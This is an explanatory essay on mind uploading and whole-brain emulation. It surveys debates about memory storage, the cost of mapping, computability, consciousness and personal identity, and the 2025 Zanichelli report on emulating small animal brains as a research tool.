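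The case that synapses store memory is weakest on the test Abraham and colleagues call mimicry. If synapses store memory, then giving an untrained animal the synaptic strengths of a trained one should give it the memory. There is very little evidence that anyone can do this. The closest attempt restored a fear memory in an animal that had already learned it. Mimicry is the most relevant test for uploading because an emulation attempts the same thing in a computer.

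Synapses also look too unstable to hold a memory for decades. Most of their proteins have half-lives of two to five days. Estimates of spine turnover in the cortex range from 4% a month to 40% in eight days, partly because opening the skull to observe spines disturbs them. Abraham and colleagues describe a possible solution, in which individual synapses keep changing while the network still gives the right output. That would help uploading, since a scan would need to capture only the synaptic strengths at the time. *Rewiring the connectome* adds that learning changes which neurons connect as well as how strongly. A scan of the wiring would still record what the person had learned so far, but to learn anything new, the emulation would also need the rules by which brains rewire.

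One rival theory holds that memories are stored inside cells, most plausibly in DNA methylation, small chemical tags on DNA that help switch genes on and off. The tags are stable and compact, and drugs that stop enzymes from attaching them can disrupt even well-established memories in rats and sea slugs. Bédécarrats and colleagues gave *Aplysia* sea slugs electric shocks to the tail until the animals overreacted to a light touch, then injected RNA from their nervous systems into slugs that had never been shocked. These slugs also overreacted, unless they were given a drug that blocks methylation.

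The RNA injection may have changed how readily the slugs reacted without transferring anything they had learned about a particular event. The memory was a general jumpiness, and the same RNA made sensory neurons in a dish more excitable. Abraham and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the result when they call it the strongest challenge yet to the synaptic theory and say that the data may be impossible to reconcile with it. In the 1960s, researchers reported similar transfers in flatworms and rats that others could not replicate. If memories are stored inside the cell, it is also hard to explain how one nucleus could keep track of which of its neuron's thousands of synapses had changed. Abraham and colleagues suggest that neurons might exchange RNA to do it, but admit this is speculative.

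Susumu Tonegawa and his colleagues at MIT take an intermediate view, which is more favorable to uploading than either of the others. They tagged the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place, then gave the mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The mice seemed to have forgotten, and the tagged cells' synapses had not strengthened as they normally would. But when the researchers activated the tagged cells with light, the mice froze in fear. The tagged cells had kept their preferential connections to one another. The researchers concluded that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that strengthening only makes it easier to recall. If so, even a fairly crude map would hold much of what a person remembers. Abraham and colleagues caution that the drug may not have stopped protein production completely, and that synapses elsewhere in the circuit may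 have escaped its effects.

Neuroscientists thus agreed less in 2016 than the phrase "clear consensus" suggested. The same collection includes an article in which Andrii Rudenko and Li-Huei Tsai propose that changes to DNA and its packaging help store long-term memories, and that synapses change when a memory is recalled. Even so, most neuroscientists, including most of the 312 who later answered a survey on the subject, lean towards synapses as the site of storage.

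Ruzeil (2015) posted Hendricks's article for discussion on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter answered the worry about molecules with much the same point Sandberg and Bostrom had made, that people can recover after their brain activity stops. This is evidence against theories that ongoing activity stores memories, but it does not show whether synapses or DNA methylation store them, because both would survive the interruption.

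In BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain*, Rafael Yuste of Columbia University says that the critical level is groups of neurons working together, rather than anything at a finer scale. He compares their joint activity to the picture on a television, which no single part of the screen contains, and would map that activity rather than take a molecular snapshot. Hayworth, by contrast, argues in *Electron Imaging Technology for Whole Brain Neural Circuit Mapping* (2012) that the information that makes a person unique is mainly digital, and that the connectome stores it redundantly enough for a copy to work.

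The amount of detail needed also depends on what the person wants to keep. The Brain Preservation Foundation gives the example of perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules that surround some neurons and may regulate how easily their synapses change. An upload built with average nets instead of the person's own might keep every memory but learn differently. Some people would accept that change and others would not, and no experiment can settle that choice.

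### The size of the job

The objection about scale is the easiest to put in numbers. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. By 2025, researchers had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes), close to the 10^22 bits Merkle calculated in 1989. Recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger and harder to trace.

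But costs have fallen fast. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and new compression methods can shrink the images up to 128-fold. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how an earlier estimate of up to 17 years to map a mouse brain made emulation seem absurd to its author, who after a year of research now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million. A human brain would generate 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data, so at the same cost per unit of data it would cost $200 billion to $280 billion. Governments have spent as much on single programmes. The mouse figure is a forecast, and the largest mouse sample mapped by 2025 was one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain.

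Recording is a harder problem than mapping. Preserved tissue does not change, so a laboratory can map it slowly or divide it among a thousand machines, but neither is possible with a living brain. The best recording methods follow about a million neurons in a mouse, around 1% of its brain, and physics may limit further improvement. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to detect single pulses. Scaling up is therefore mostly a matter of money if a preserved brain contains everything an emulation needs, but more money may not help if some of what it needs exists only in a living person's activity, as Yuste's view might imply.

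Neuroscientists have disagreed by several orders of magnitude about when mind uploading might be possible. In 2015, Miller wrote of thousands or even millions of years, while Winfried Denk, who invented a technique for imaging brain tissue in bulk, thought a digital replica of a person's mind might be possible in about 40 years.

### Whether a brain is computable

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist then at Duke University, argued in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015) that mind uploading will never be possible. He wrote the book with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. Nicolelis, who built the brain-controlled exoskeleton in which a paralysed man kicked off the 2014 World Cup, repeated the argument in a 2018 book chapter and in *The true creator of everything* (2020). According to a review by Pacífico and Dantas (2023), *The Relativistic Brain* describes the brain as a hybrid of digital and analogue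 parts. The digital part is neurons' pulses, and the analogue part is the electromagnetic fields that large groups of neurons generate. Nicolelis and Cicurel hold that no computer can calculate how these fields arise or what they do.

Nicolelis gave further reasons in an interview with the journalist Kathleen Miles. He said the Church–Turing thesis was about mathematical functions, and nobody should have applied it to nature. He also said that evolution was a long series of accidents that no one could repeat, and that you cannot reverse-engineer something "if you have not built the thing". He considered brains as unpredictable as stock markets, and said that you can create a Google but cannot predict what he will search for tomorrow.

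Nicolelis is right that the Church-Turing thesis concerned step-by-step calculation, and that the physical version Sandberg and Bostrom rely on is a separate conjecture. The rest of his case is weaker. A function is non-computable when no program can produce its values, however long it runs, and that is different from being unpredictable. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, an upload would only have to search as the original person might, not predict that person's next search. Biologists worked out the genetic code without building it or rerunning its evolution. Engineers routinely calculate electromagnetic fields, and those in the brain obey the same equations.

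If the fields do influence thought, a model made only of synapses would leave out something important. Experimenters can test for this influence, and to confirm it they would have to show that fields as weak as the brain's own alter the timing of neurons' firing. The 2020 book has a chapter subtitled "it all comes down to one picotesla of magnetic power", and a picotesla is about 50 million times weaker than the Earth's magnetic field.

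Roger Penrose reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the brain depends on quantum states, which most physicists expect to collapse far too fast to matter to neurons. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that supporters of Penrose have disputed the best-known calculation, by the physicist Max Tegmark, and that some report quantum effects at room temperature in microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells. These reports remain contested. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), sees no reason to think Penrose is right. But if the brain did depend on large-scale quantum states, the work of simulating it on an ordinary computer could grow exponentially with the number of particles, making the simulation impossible in practice.

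Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a more careful case in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which argues against artificial general intelligence but bases its argument on the brain. They accept that the brain is physical and that a computer could run a model of it if anyone had one, but they claim that nobody can ever get that model. They class brains as complex systems, which are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens to one system over time can differ from the average over many.

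They illustrate this with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average fortune across a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about as often as they lose, and a win followed by a loss multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected fortune is about 131 times the stake, while a typical player has about half of 1% of the stake left. Averages over past data can therefore be very poor predictions for one individual.

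This is a good reason to distrust a model trained only on a person's past behaviour. An emulation copies the brain's parts instead. Landgrebe and Smith reply that no one could specify those parts, because that would take the quantum state of some 10^26 particles and everything in the environment that affects them. But researchers already model ion channels without knowing the state of every particle, and what they need to know depends on whether scale separation holds. Landgrebe and Smith also object that a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one of the many courses its life might take. That is a serious limitation for predicting the future, but not for uploading, since a person lives only one life.

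Aaronson's essay raises the further possibility that the brain depends on quantum states that the laws of physics make impossible to copy. A computer could then simulate something like a brain, but no scan could capture a particular person's brain. The proposal is testable, but there is no evidence for it so far.

### The body and its surroundings

Brains also depend on bodies. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, an essay critical of connectomics, states that "the behavior of organisms is not the behavior of their brains." Nervous systems develop inside a particular body, which acts in surroundings that mean something to it, and the essay argues that none of this history appears on a map. The MIT bioengineer Alan Jasanoff makes a related argument in *The Biological Mind* (2018), that people credit the brain with too much of what the body and environment do. The hormones Miller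 mentioned, which help drive motivation, are one example of the body's influence. The hungry worm is a simple one, since the state of its body determines which circuits it uses.

The reply to this objection is to simulate the body too, and Sandberg and Bostrom's list of assumptions already includes some of it. In an article that Slashdot reposted in 2025, a neuroscientist wrote that this would involve sight, hearing, touch, movement, heartbeat, the daily rhythm and "thousands of other things". But a body may not need to be simulated as precisely as a brain. People who lose their sight, or all feeling below the neck, go through a great deal but are usually still recognisable to their friends. No single sense seems to be essential to being a particular person, although all of these people still have blood, hormones and a gut.

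Modellers have begun to test how much of the body a brain emulation needs. Simulations of the worm now connect its nervous system to a model body moving through a model environment, and reproduce basic behaviour. Most brain models still have no body. If adding more of the body improves a model's predictions only up to a point, that point is a measure of how much an emulation needs. The stronger claim, that a mind consists partly of its interactions with the actual world, is harder to test, because even a convincing simulated world would still be a simulation.

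## Philosophers' objections about consciousness and identity

Even if researchers overcame every difficulty described so far, and a computer ran an emulation that talked, remembered and behaved just as the scanned person had, anyone considering a scan would still have two questions. Would the emulation be conscious, so that being it felt like something? And would it be the same person, or somebody new with the same memories? It is possible to answer yes to one and no to the other. According to an article for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, the inventor Ray Kurzweil says yes to both, the philosopher John Searle said no to both, and the philosopher Susan Schneider thinks an upload could be conscious without being you.

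### Simulated storms and simulated computers

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to others. The rules are so good that people outside think they are exchanging notes with a Chinese speaker. The person understands none of the notes, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either, since it only shuffles symbols according to rules. In a 2020 survey, two-thirds of the philosophers who answered a question about the room agreed that there is no understanding in it.

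Searle considered the objection that the program should copy the brain instead of the conversation. He imagined the person in the room working a system of water pipes with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, opening and closing the valves in the order in which the synapses would act. He still thought nobody there would understand Chinese, because the pipes would reproduce the pattern of firing but not whatever it is about neurons that produces a mind, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. Searle allowed that some other material might produce a mind if it had the same causal powers as neurons, but he thought running a program would not be enough.

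John Searle argued that simulating a brain no more produces a mind than simulating a rainstorm makes anyone wet. The storm shows that simulating a process doesn't always produce it, but not that it never does. David Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Being a computer depends only on how the parts affect one another, and Chalmers calls such a property an organisational invariant. If consciousness is an organisational invariant, a good enough emulation will be conscious. Substrate independence is the claim that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. Searle also imagined a system of water pipes and valves that copies the brain's synapses and, he argued, understands nothing. This example doesn't settle the matter, because picturing a few valves gives little idea of what a hundred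 trillion would do.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In a 2010 article on the singularity, Chalmers argued that uploads could be conscious. The article drew 26 contributions to a symposium, according to *The Singularity*, his reply to them. The anthology *Intelligence Unbound* (2014) reprinted the article's part about uploading, followed by a rebuttal from the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci.

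Chalmers starts by assuming that a computer can calculate what each part of the brain does, which Nicolelis and Penrose dispute. If the assumption holds, engineers could in principle build a replacement for any neuron that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. They could then replace the neurons one at a time, much as Moravec's surgeon did. Each replacement sends its neighbours the signals they would have received anyway, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The patient keeps saying that the sky looks blue and that nothing feels different. By the end no neurons are left, and Chalmers sees three possibilities: the patient's consciousness vanished at a single step, faded over many steps, or stayed.

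Chalmers imagines replacing a patient's neurons one by one with silicon copies. If consciousness vanished at a single step, one neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none. For anyone who accepts that, he proposes replacing that neuron in smaller and smaller parts, until they have to claim that a speck of one cell switched consciousness off. If consciousness faded gradually, the patient would at some point be seeing in black and white, say, while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that someone whose mind works normally could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would remain throughout and that a complete emulation would be conscious too. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he also argued that the emulation's experiences would be the same as the original's. Otherwise, someone could switch a patient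 back and forth between a neural circuit and its silicon copy, and the patient's experience of red would keep changing to blue without the patient noticing.

The step about fading is the easiest to attack. The legal philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, suspects that it may assume what Chalmers wants to prove, because only someone who already links experience to function will find it absurd that one could change without the other. People can also lose a great deal of awareness without noticing. After some strokes to the right side of the brain, patients stop being aware of the left half of their world and often insist that nothing is missing. But their behaviour changes, and they may leave the food on the left side of the plate, for instance, whereas Chalmers's patient would behave normally in every way. Mogensen argues in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that if the boundary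 between conscious and unconscious is vague, and if conscious activity depends on large groups of neurons working as a whole, then consciousness could disappear over a short run of replacements, without any single neuron making the difference and without a long stretch of dimmed experience.

Danaher also objects that Chalmers assumes a perfect functional copy when nobody knows which details of the brain such a copy would need. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the argument only requires a replacement to send its neighbours the right signals, and experimenters could check that without knowing anything about consciousness. But any real emulation would be an approximation, and Chalmers's argument covers only exact copies.

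### Koch and the wrong kind of computer

The neuroscientist Christof Koch accepts that a machine could be conscious but denies that an ordinary computer could, even if it ran a perfect emulation of a brain. He bases this view on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised. As Tononi and Koch explain in *Consciousness* (2014), the theory assigns a system a number, Φ (phi). A system's present state makes some past and future states more likely than others, and Φ measures how much these probabilities change when the system is cut at its weakest link. If the cut changes nothing, Φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience. According to the theory, how conscious a system is depends on its Φ, and where several groupings of parts overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

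On this theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a machine act on one another, and the program is irrelevant. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and Koch expect a digital computer to have very low Φ because what each transistor does next depends on only a tiny fraction of the others. They compare consciousness to mass, since a simulated star does not bend the space around the computer. However, *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that an artificial brain built from silicon parts with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious as people are. An uploader who believed the theory would therefore need a machine with physical parts wired like neurons, which would probably be much harder to build than a program for a general-purpose computer.

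The main evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse through a person's skull and record the brain's electrical response. The response is complex and widespread in people who are awake. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in some patients with brain damage, it is either local or uniform. These results fit the idea that consciousness depends on integration, but the experiments tested only brains, so they provide little evidence about whether computers could be conscious. Functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what the parts of a system do for one another, could accept all of these results.

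Koch also has to explain what happens to Chalmers's patient if an ordinary computer connected by radio takes over each neuron's work. The patient's behaviour never changes, yet integrated information theory implies that consciousness must disappear at some point. Tononi and Koch can accept a sudden loss because their theory already predicts something similar. They write that if surgeons could gradually weaken the 200 million fibres joining the brain's two halves, a minimal change would at some moment split one mind into two. This prediction gives them a principled reason to reject Chalmers's claim that sudden disappearance is implausible. But their view also implies that consciousness makes no difference to what anyone says about it. An exact emulation of Koch's brain on such a computer would give the same lectures on the theory and insist that it was conscious, although the theory implies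 that it would not be.

Pigliucci's objections are closer to Searle's. He writes that a computer model of photosynthesis makes no sugar, however accurate it is. *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, replies that brains evolved to produce movement, and an emulation connected to a robot would really move it. This is a good answer for intelligence, but it leaves open whether experience is more like sugar, which a simulation doesn't make, or like arithmetic, which an emulated calculator really does.

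Pigliucci's argument from materials is better. He argues that only carbon, and perhaps silicon, can form molecules complex enough for life. He therefore doubts that a working neuron could be made of just any material, since it has to grow, form synapses and respond to chemicals. He concedes that whether silicon neurons could do this is an "exclusively empirical question". In his second post for the IEET, Danaher accepts this argument. He does not accept Pigliucci's appeal to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that all thinking is computation, because Pigliucci gives none of Fodor's reasons.

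### One scan, two claimants

Even if the upload is conscious, it may not be the person who was scanned. An identical twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experiences as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not save you. Chalmers concludes that having the same organisation as someone is not enough to be that person.

He then describes a man called Dave whose brain is scanned without damage. Afterwards there are two conscious beings who remember Dave's childhood, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had destroyed the brain, DigiDave would be exactly the same. If he isn't Dave when BioDave survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. If it couldn't, a destructive scan would kill Dave.

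What follows depends on what makes someone the same person over time:

- On the biological view, a person survives as long as their brain or body does. BioDave is Dave, DigiDave never is, and a destructive scan is death.
- On the psychological view, a person survives through memories, beliefs and character that carry on in the right way. This favours uploading, but both Daves qualify. They can't both be Dave, because then they would be each other, and one of them may be hungry while the other isn't. Some philosophers therefore say that a person survives as whoever is the closest continuation. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave was gone, so whether he was Dave could depend on whether a technician in another room had remembered to destroy the brain.
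- On the view of the philosopher Derek Parfit, being the same person is not what matters. What matters is the psychological connection, which Dave has to both, so he survives as both without being identical to either. It is still unclear who gets the house.

Parfit developed his view for a case in which surgeons divide a brain and each half goes on living in a new body. Danaher thinks applying it to uploading is a stretch, because the two halves have equal claims to be the original person, whereas BioDave is simply Dave with a new name. Parfit's supporters can answer that BioDave and the upload differ only in material, and that whether material matters is the question in dispute.

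Pigliucci reaches the same conclusion as the argument about the two Daves and calls destructive uploading suicide or murder. But Danaher points out that Chalmers had already set out that argument, and that Pigliucci ignores gradual replacement, the method Chalmers thought people were most likely to survive. If surgeons replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month, it would be odd to say that he died in any particular month. If Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before, the Dave of month 100 is the original. One could reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might be killing everyone. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He is inclined to be optimistic about a destructive scan but would hesitate to undergo one.

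Joseph Corabi and Schneider, in the chapter after Pigliucci's, are pessimistic about both methods and think gradual replacement raises the same problems as an instant scan. Schneider has also argued that ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space, while an uploaded brain does not, because a scanner measures it in one place and a computer builds a model in another, or in several places at once. This seems a stronger objection to scanning than to gradual replacement, in which each new part takes the place of an old one while the rest keeps working.

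Some critics think the case for uploading relies on a hidden idea of the soul. The physicist Mark Gubrud has argued since at least 2003 that when Moravec speaks of a "pattern" moving from brain to machine, the pattern plays the role that the soul used to play. In 2010 the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, made the same argument at a transhumanist conference at Harvard. The objection is fair against anyone who says that something travels out of the brain, but it doesn't apply to Parfit's followers, who think that nothing travels and that a copy of the right kind is as good as survival. Moravec promised that the patient would notice nothing, and Gubrud replies that somebody killed instantly by a bomb notices nothing either. Moravec's operation, unlike the bomb, leaves someone to ask, but that person would give the same answer whether they were the patient or a replacement.

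In a 2020 survey of about 1,000 philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and 28% that it is survival. They were more evenly divided over a teleporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, with 40% choosing death and 35% survival. Both cases involve copying, so the difference probably reflects doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious. Philosophers' answers also tend to follow from their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey, 67% of those who held the psychological view thought that people would survive the teleporter, against 12% of those who held the biological view.

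### Hayworth's answer

The most forceful reply from an advocate is Hayworth's *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010). It opens with a man who refuses an operation on a bulging artery because surgeons would have to stop his heart and cool him to 10°C, stopping his brain activity for an hour. He reasons that he wouldn't come back, and he dies when the artery bursts. The operation is real, and many patients have recovered from it. Hayworth predicts that our grandchildren will say bad philosophy also killed people who could have had their brains preserved and uploaded but refused.

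Hayworth divides the self into a "point of view" self, which is whatever someone is experiencing at the moment, and a "memory" self, which is the store of memories, skills and habits in the brain's wiring. He argues that the point of view self is tiny and hardly differs between people, since anyone standing in the same corner of a room sees much the same thing. A hiker whose stroke destroyed the ability to understand speech might not find out until someone spoke to them. The musician Clive Wearing, who lost nearly all memory of his past and cannot form new memories, still seems normal while playing the piano. Hayworth thinks that people always feel uniquely themselves only because they can call up their memories so quickly, just as they think they see their whole field of vision sharply because they can look anywhere in a fraction of a second. In his view, the memory self makes each person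 unique, and a scan could copy it.

Hayworth then tells a story in which a researcher is about to duplicate a man named John molecule by molecule. The researcher asks which John should get a pinprick afterwards, and John says it makes no difference. Once there are two Johns, the one chosen for the pinprick is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth takes this to show that people are illogical about the self.

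But John's two answers are consistent. Before the copying, both future Johns will remember being him, so on the psychological view he has equal reason to care about each. Afterwards, the John who gets the pinprick will remember the last ten minutes of only one John's life, so that John has good reason to be more worried, even if he doesn't believe in special atoms. The operation on the artery also proves less than Hayworth suggests. Like the recoveries from near-drowning that Sandberg and Bostrom cited, it shows that a person can survive a pause in brain activity, but the patient wakes with the same brain, so holders of the biological view would expect the patient to survive.

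The larger problem is that Hayworth considers only two candidates for the self, experience and memory, and leaves out the living brain that has both. He may be right to leave it out, but his only argument is that the brain's atoms are always being replaced, which biological theorists already accept. He also writes that science provides only facts and that everyone must decide what to count as their true self. If so, someone who identifies with their body and refuses uploading has made no mistake, and their death can't be blamed on bad philosophy.

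### Whether the arguments kept neuroscientists away

Hayworth also says in his essay that funding for brain preservation was almost non-existent in 2010 and that only a handful of researchers worldwide were pursuing it seriously. He blames bad philosophy. His evidence is his own conversations with scientifically educated people who rejected uploading.

Some scientists have made the philosophers' objections. Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogs for The NESS, a sceptics' society, writes that an upload might think it was you but would "just be a copy", and Koch's objection is about consciousness. But Hendricks and Miller's arguments in 2015 were mainly about what we cannot learn from a dead brain. In Freethought Blogs' *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), the biologist P. Z. Myers rejected the plan to slice and scan a brain because he had tried to preserve zebrafish brains, which are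 a fraction of a millimetre across, and could not keep even those in a state much like life. In Freethought Blogs' *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), he agreed with Miller, but said that the brain's complexity was only part of his reason. Thinking about consciousness does not always put neuroscientists off uploading. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), Michael Graziano, who studies consciousness, thinks that "there are no laws of physics to prevent it", though it may take centuries.

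The timing doesn't fit Hayworth's explanation very well either. Much of the argument over copies went on among transhumanists and philosophers, and the philosophers were taking the idea more seriously over time. Wang says in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* that uploading now deserves serious philosophical attention, though he concludes that it cannot work. He argues that if the upload isn't conscious, its survival is pointless, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to the upload and not to you.

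The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation set these questions aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues state in their preface that they don't address consciousness or the preservation of personality. This shows that the technical work can go ahead without answers, but it is weak evidence about what deterred other people. Anyone put off by the philosophy would not have been writing a technical report, and some authors may avoid the subject so as not to alarm potential colleagues. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the motives they list are understanding the brain, testing treatments and building safer AI. None of these requires an emulation to preserve anyone's identity, so agreeing with Novella about copies gives a neurologist no reason to object to emulating a fly.

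## The case for brain emulation as a research tool

Many of the people who now work on brain emulation want a working model of a brain so they can try things that would be slow, expensive or impossible to try on a living one. They aren't trying to copy anyone in particular, so the question of whether the copy is the same person doesn't arise. The fullest statement of this position is the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

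The report began in November 2024, when Maximilian Schons, a doctor who runs a research consultancy, and Isaak Freeman of MIT set out to write a magazine article on brain emulation. Schons recalls on the report's project page that they soon found they "lacked the basis for half our claims", because the evidence was scattered across hundreds of papers and many private conversations. Their co-authors were Niccolò Zanichelli of the Amaranth Foundation, Philip Shiu, who models fly brains, and Anton Arkhipov, who models the mouse's visual cortex at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle. Another 41 experts helped with the 175-page report, which appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in final form in January 2026.

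The preprint names the Fieldcrest Foundation as its funder. The project page lists Fieldcrest Ventures, the Foresight Institute (a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies) and Schons's own company, which coordinated the work. Shiu owns shares in Eon Systems, a startup that builds brain emulations. None of this is hidden, and it doesn't make the technical chapters wrong, but the authors want the field to grow, and they write in the preface that they hope the report will "attract new talent".

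The preface sets aside ethics, social effects, consciousness and personality. It gives an informed guess that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, or at most about 5,000 counting those who do overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, preferably while it is doing something. They then kill the animal, preserve its brain and map the wiring. Recording has to come first because mapping destroys the brain. Finally, they build a computer model with the mapped wiring and adjust the unknown quantities, such as the strength of each synapse, until the model's activity matches the recordings.

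Researchers can then test the model on recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body or a robot and compare its movements with the animal's. Its errors give clues about what the laboratory failed to measure. Many different settings of a model may fit passive recordings equally well, so one proposal is for experimenters to switch chosen neurons on or off in the living animal and check whether the model responds the same way.

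### The test for a minimal emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation requires the model's update rule to correspond to the brain's, which nobody can check directly. Zanichelli and colleagues keep the definition but add a practical checklist for what they call a minimal brain emulation. The final edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, reduces it to five requirements:

- **Coverage.** The model has to include approximately all of the brain's neurons. A model of a single region has to invent the signals arriving from everywhere else. The preprint set the threshold for a "whole brain" at 90% of neurons, and the final edition raised it to 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.
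- **Wiring.** An accurate connectome has to fix the connections, synapse by synapse. This excludes models that wire neurons up at random or by statistical rules, however many neurons they have.
- **Cell types.** The model has to distinguish different kinds of neuron.
- **Neurons.** Each one must be at least a "point neuron", which adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at one spot and fires when the total passes a threshold. This is simpler than a real neuron, because it ignores what happens along the dendrites, but it does produce spikes. The units in most artificial neural networks do not.
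- **Timing.** The model has to run in steps fine enough to follow individual spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second.

A model that passes is only a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues say its accuracy must be measured separately, by comparing the model with the animal, and they complain that the field has no agreed way to do this.

The list leaves out plasticity, the change in connections that comes with experience, and neuromodulation, though the report's own scale for grading models includes both. A model could therefore meet all five requirements without being able to learn, or to behave differently when the animal is hungry. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones and other modulatory systems, and some cells that aren't neurons. By his account no existing model has all of these. The five requirements are a defensible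 way to sort today's models, but someone who hears that a laboratory has achieved a "minimal brain emulation" could easily expect much more than the term means.

### Small animals first

The strategy follows from faster progress in mapping neurons than in recording them. Recording every neuron in a mouse is expected to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, so a model of a mouse brain will need a way to infer what most of its neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules.

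Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn which details a brain model needs by studying worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, whose brains are small enough for researchers to measure nearly everything. They would collect activity, wiring and molecular labels from the same individual animals, then build models with various details left out. If a model without glia predicts the animal as well as one with glia, modellers can leave glia out. They would apply the resulting rules to models of larger brains. Meanwhile, engineers would work on cheaper mapping and on computers that can move data between processors fast enough, both of which mammal brains require in any case.

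One attraction of the programme is that it would let researchers test the disagreement between Hendricks and Hayworth. Hayworth thinks that an expert who knew enough about cell types could predict a neuron's behaviour from a good enough scan. A laboratory with both a scan and a recording from the same fish can check such predictions.

However, rules learned in one species may not hold in another. Only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire spikes, so a rule that works for the worm could fail in a mouse. Methods don't transfer easily either, since each species needs its own genetic tools and way of keeping the animal still. Schons expects zebrafish to come first, which helps because fish, like mice, are vertebrates. He guesses that an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years for about $100 million, a mouse emulation in the 2030s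 for around $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

The authors don't think university laboratories can do all this alone. They trace the failure of early attempts to model the worm partly to immature instruments and partly to the lack of a single group controlling every step from recording to modelling. That experience, they write, contributed directly to the invention of the focused research organisation (FRO), a nonprofit startup with a full-time team and a fixed lifespan that builds one tool or dataset, hands it over and closes. Adam Marblestone, who co-founded the nonprofit Convergent Research to create such organisations, and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio describe the idea in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an August 2025 essay for the think tank IFP.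 They argue that a university can't assign dozens of engineers to a single five-year goal without disrupting careers that depend on grants and tenure. Companies won't do it because a connectome that anyone can download earns its maker very little.

### Who is doing the work

The main public programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 and expects to run for ten years. According to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, it aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain. Schons gives two nearer targets, which are to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the equipment to scan all of it by 2033. One funding call, NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, sets no budget limit and accepts applications until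 February 2027. The Allen Institute has a grant under the programme for a high-speed electron-microscopy pipeline, which FindATrial's *Mapping the connections in the mouse brain using advanced imaging techniques* describes as a way to understand brain disorders. The programme's stated goal is a map, and laboratories can accept its funding without having any opinion on emulation.

Cutting the cost of proofreading has become the central task for several groups. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that proofreading the map of one mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for taking the pictures. In 2025 Google Research introduced PATHFINDER, a program trained on the shapes of real neurons that rejects implausible joins and reduces the human work about 80-fold. Google has also worked with Harvard and the Janelia Research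 Campus on a zebrafish larva, recording its activity before mapping its brain, which provides the kind of paired data the strategy calls for. That project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

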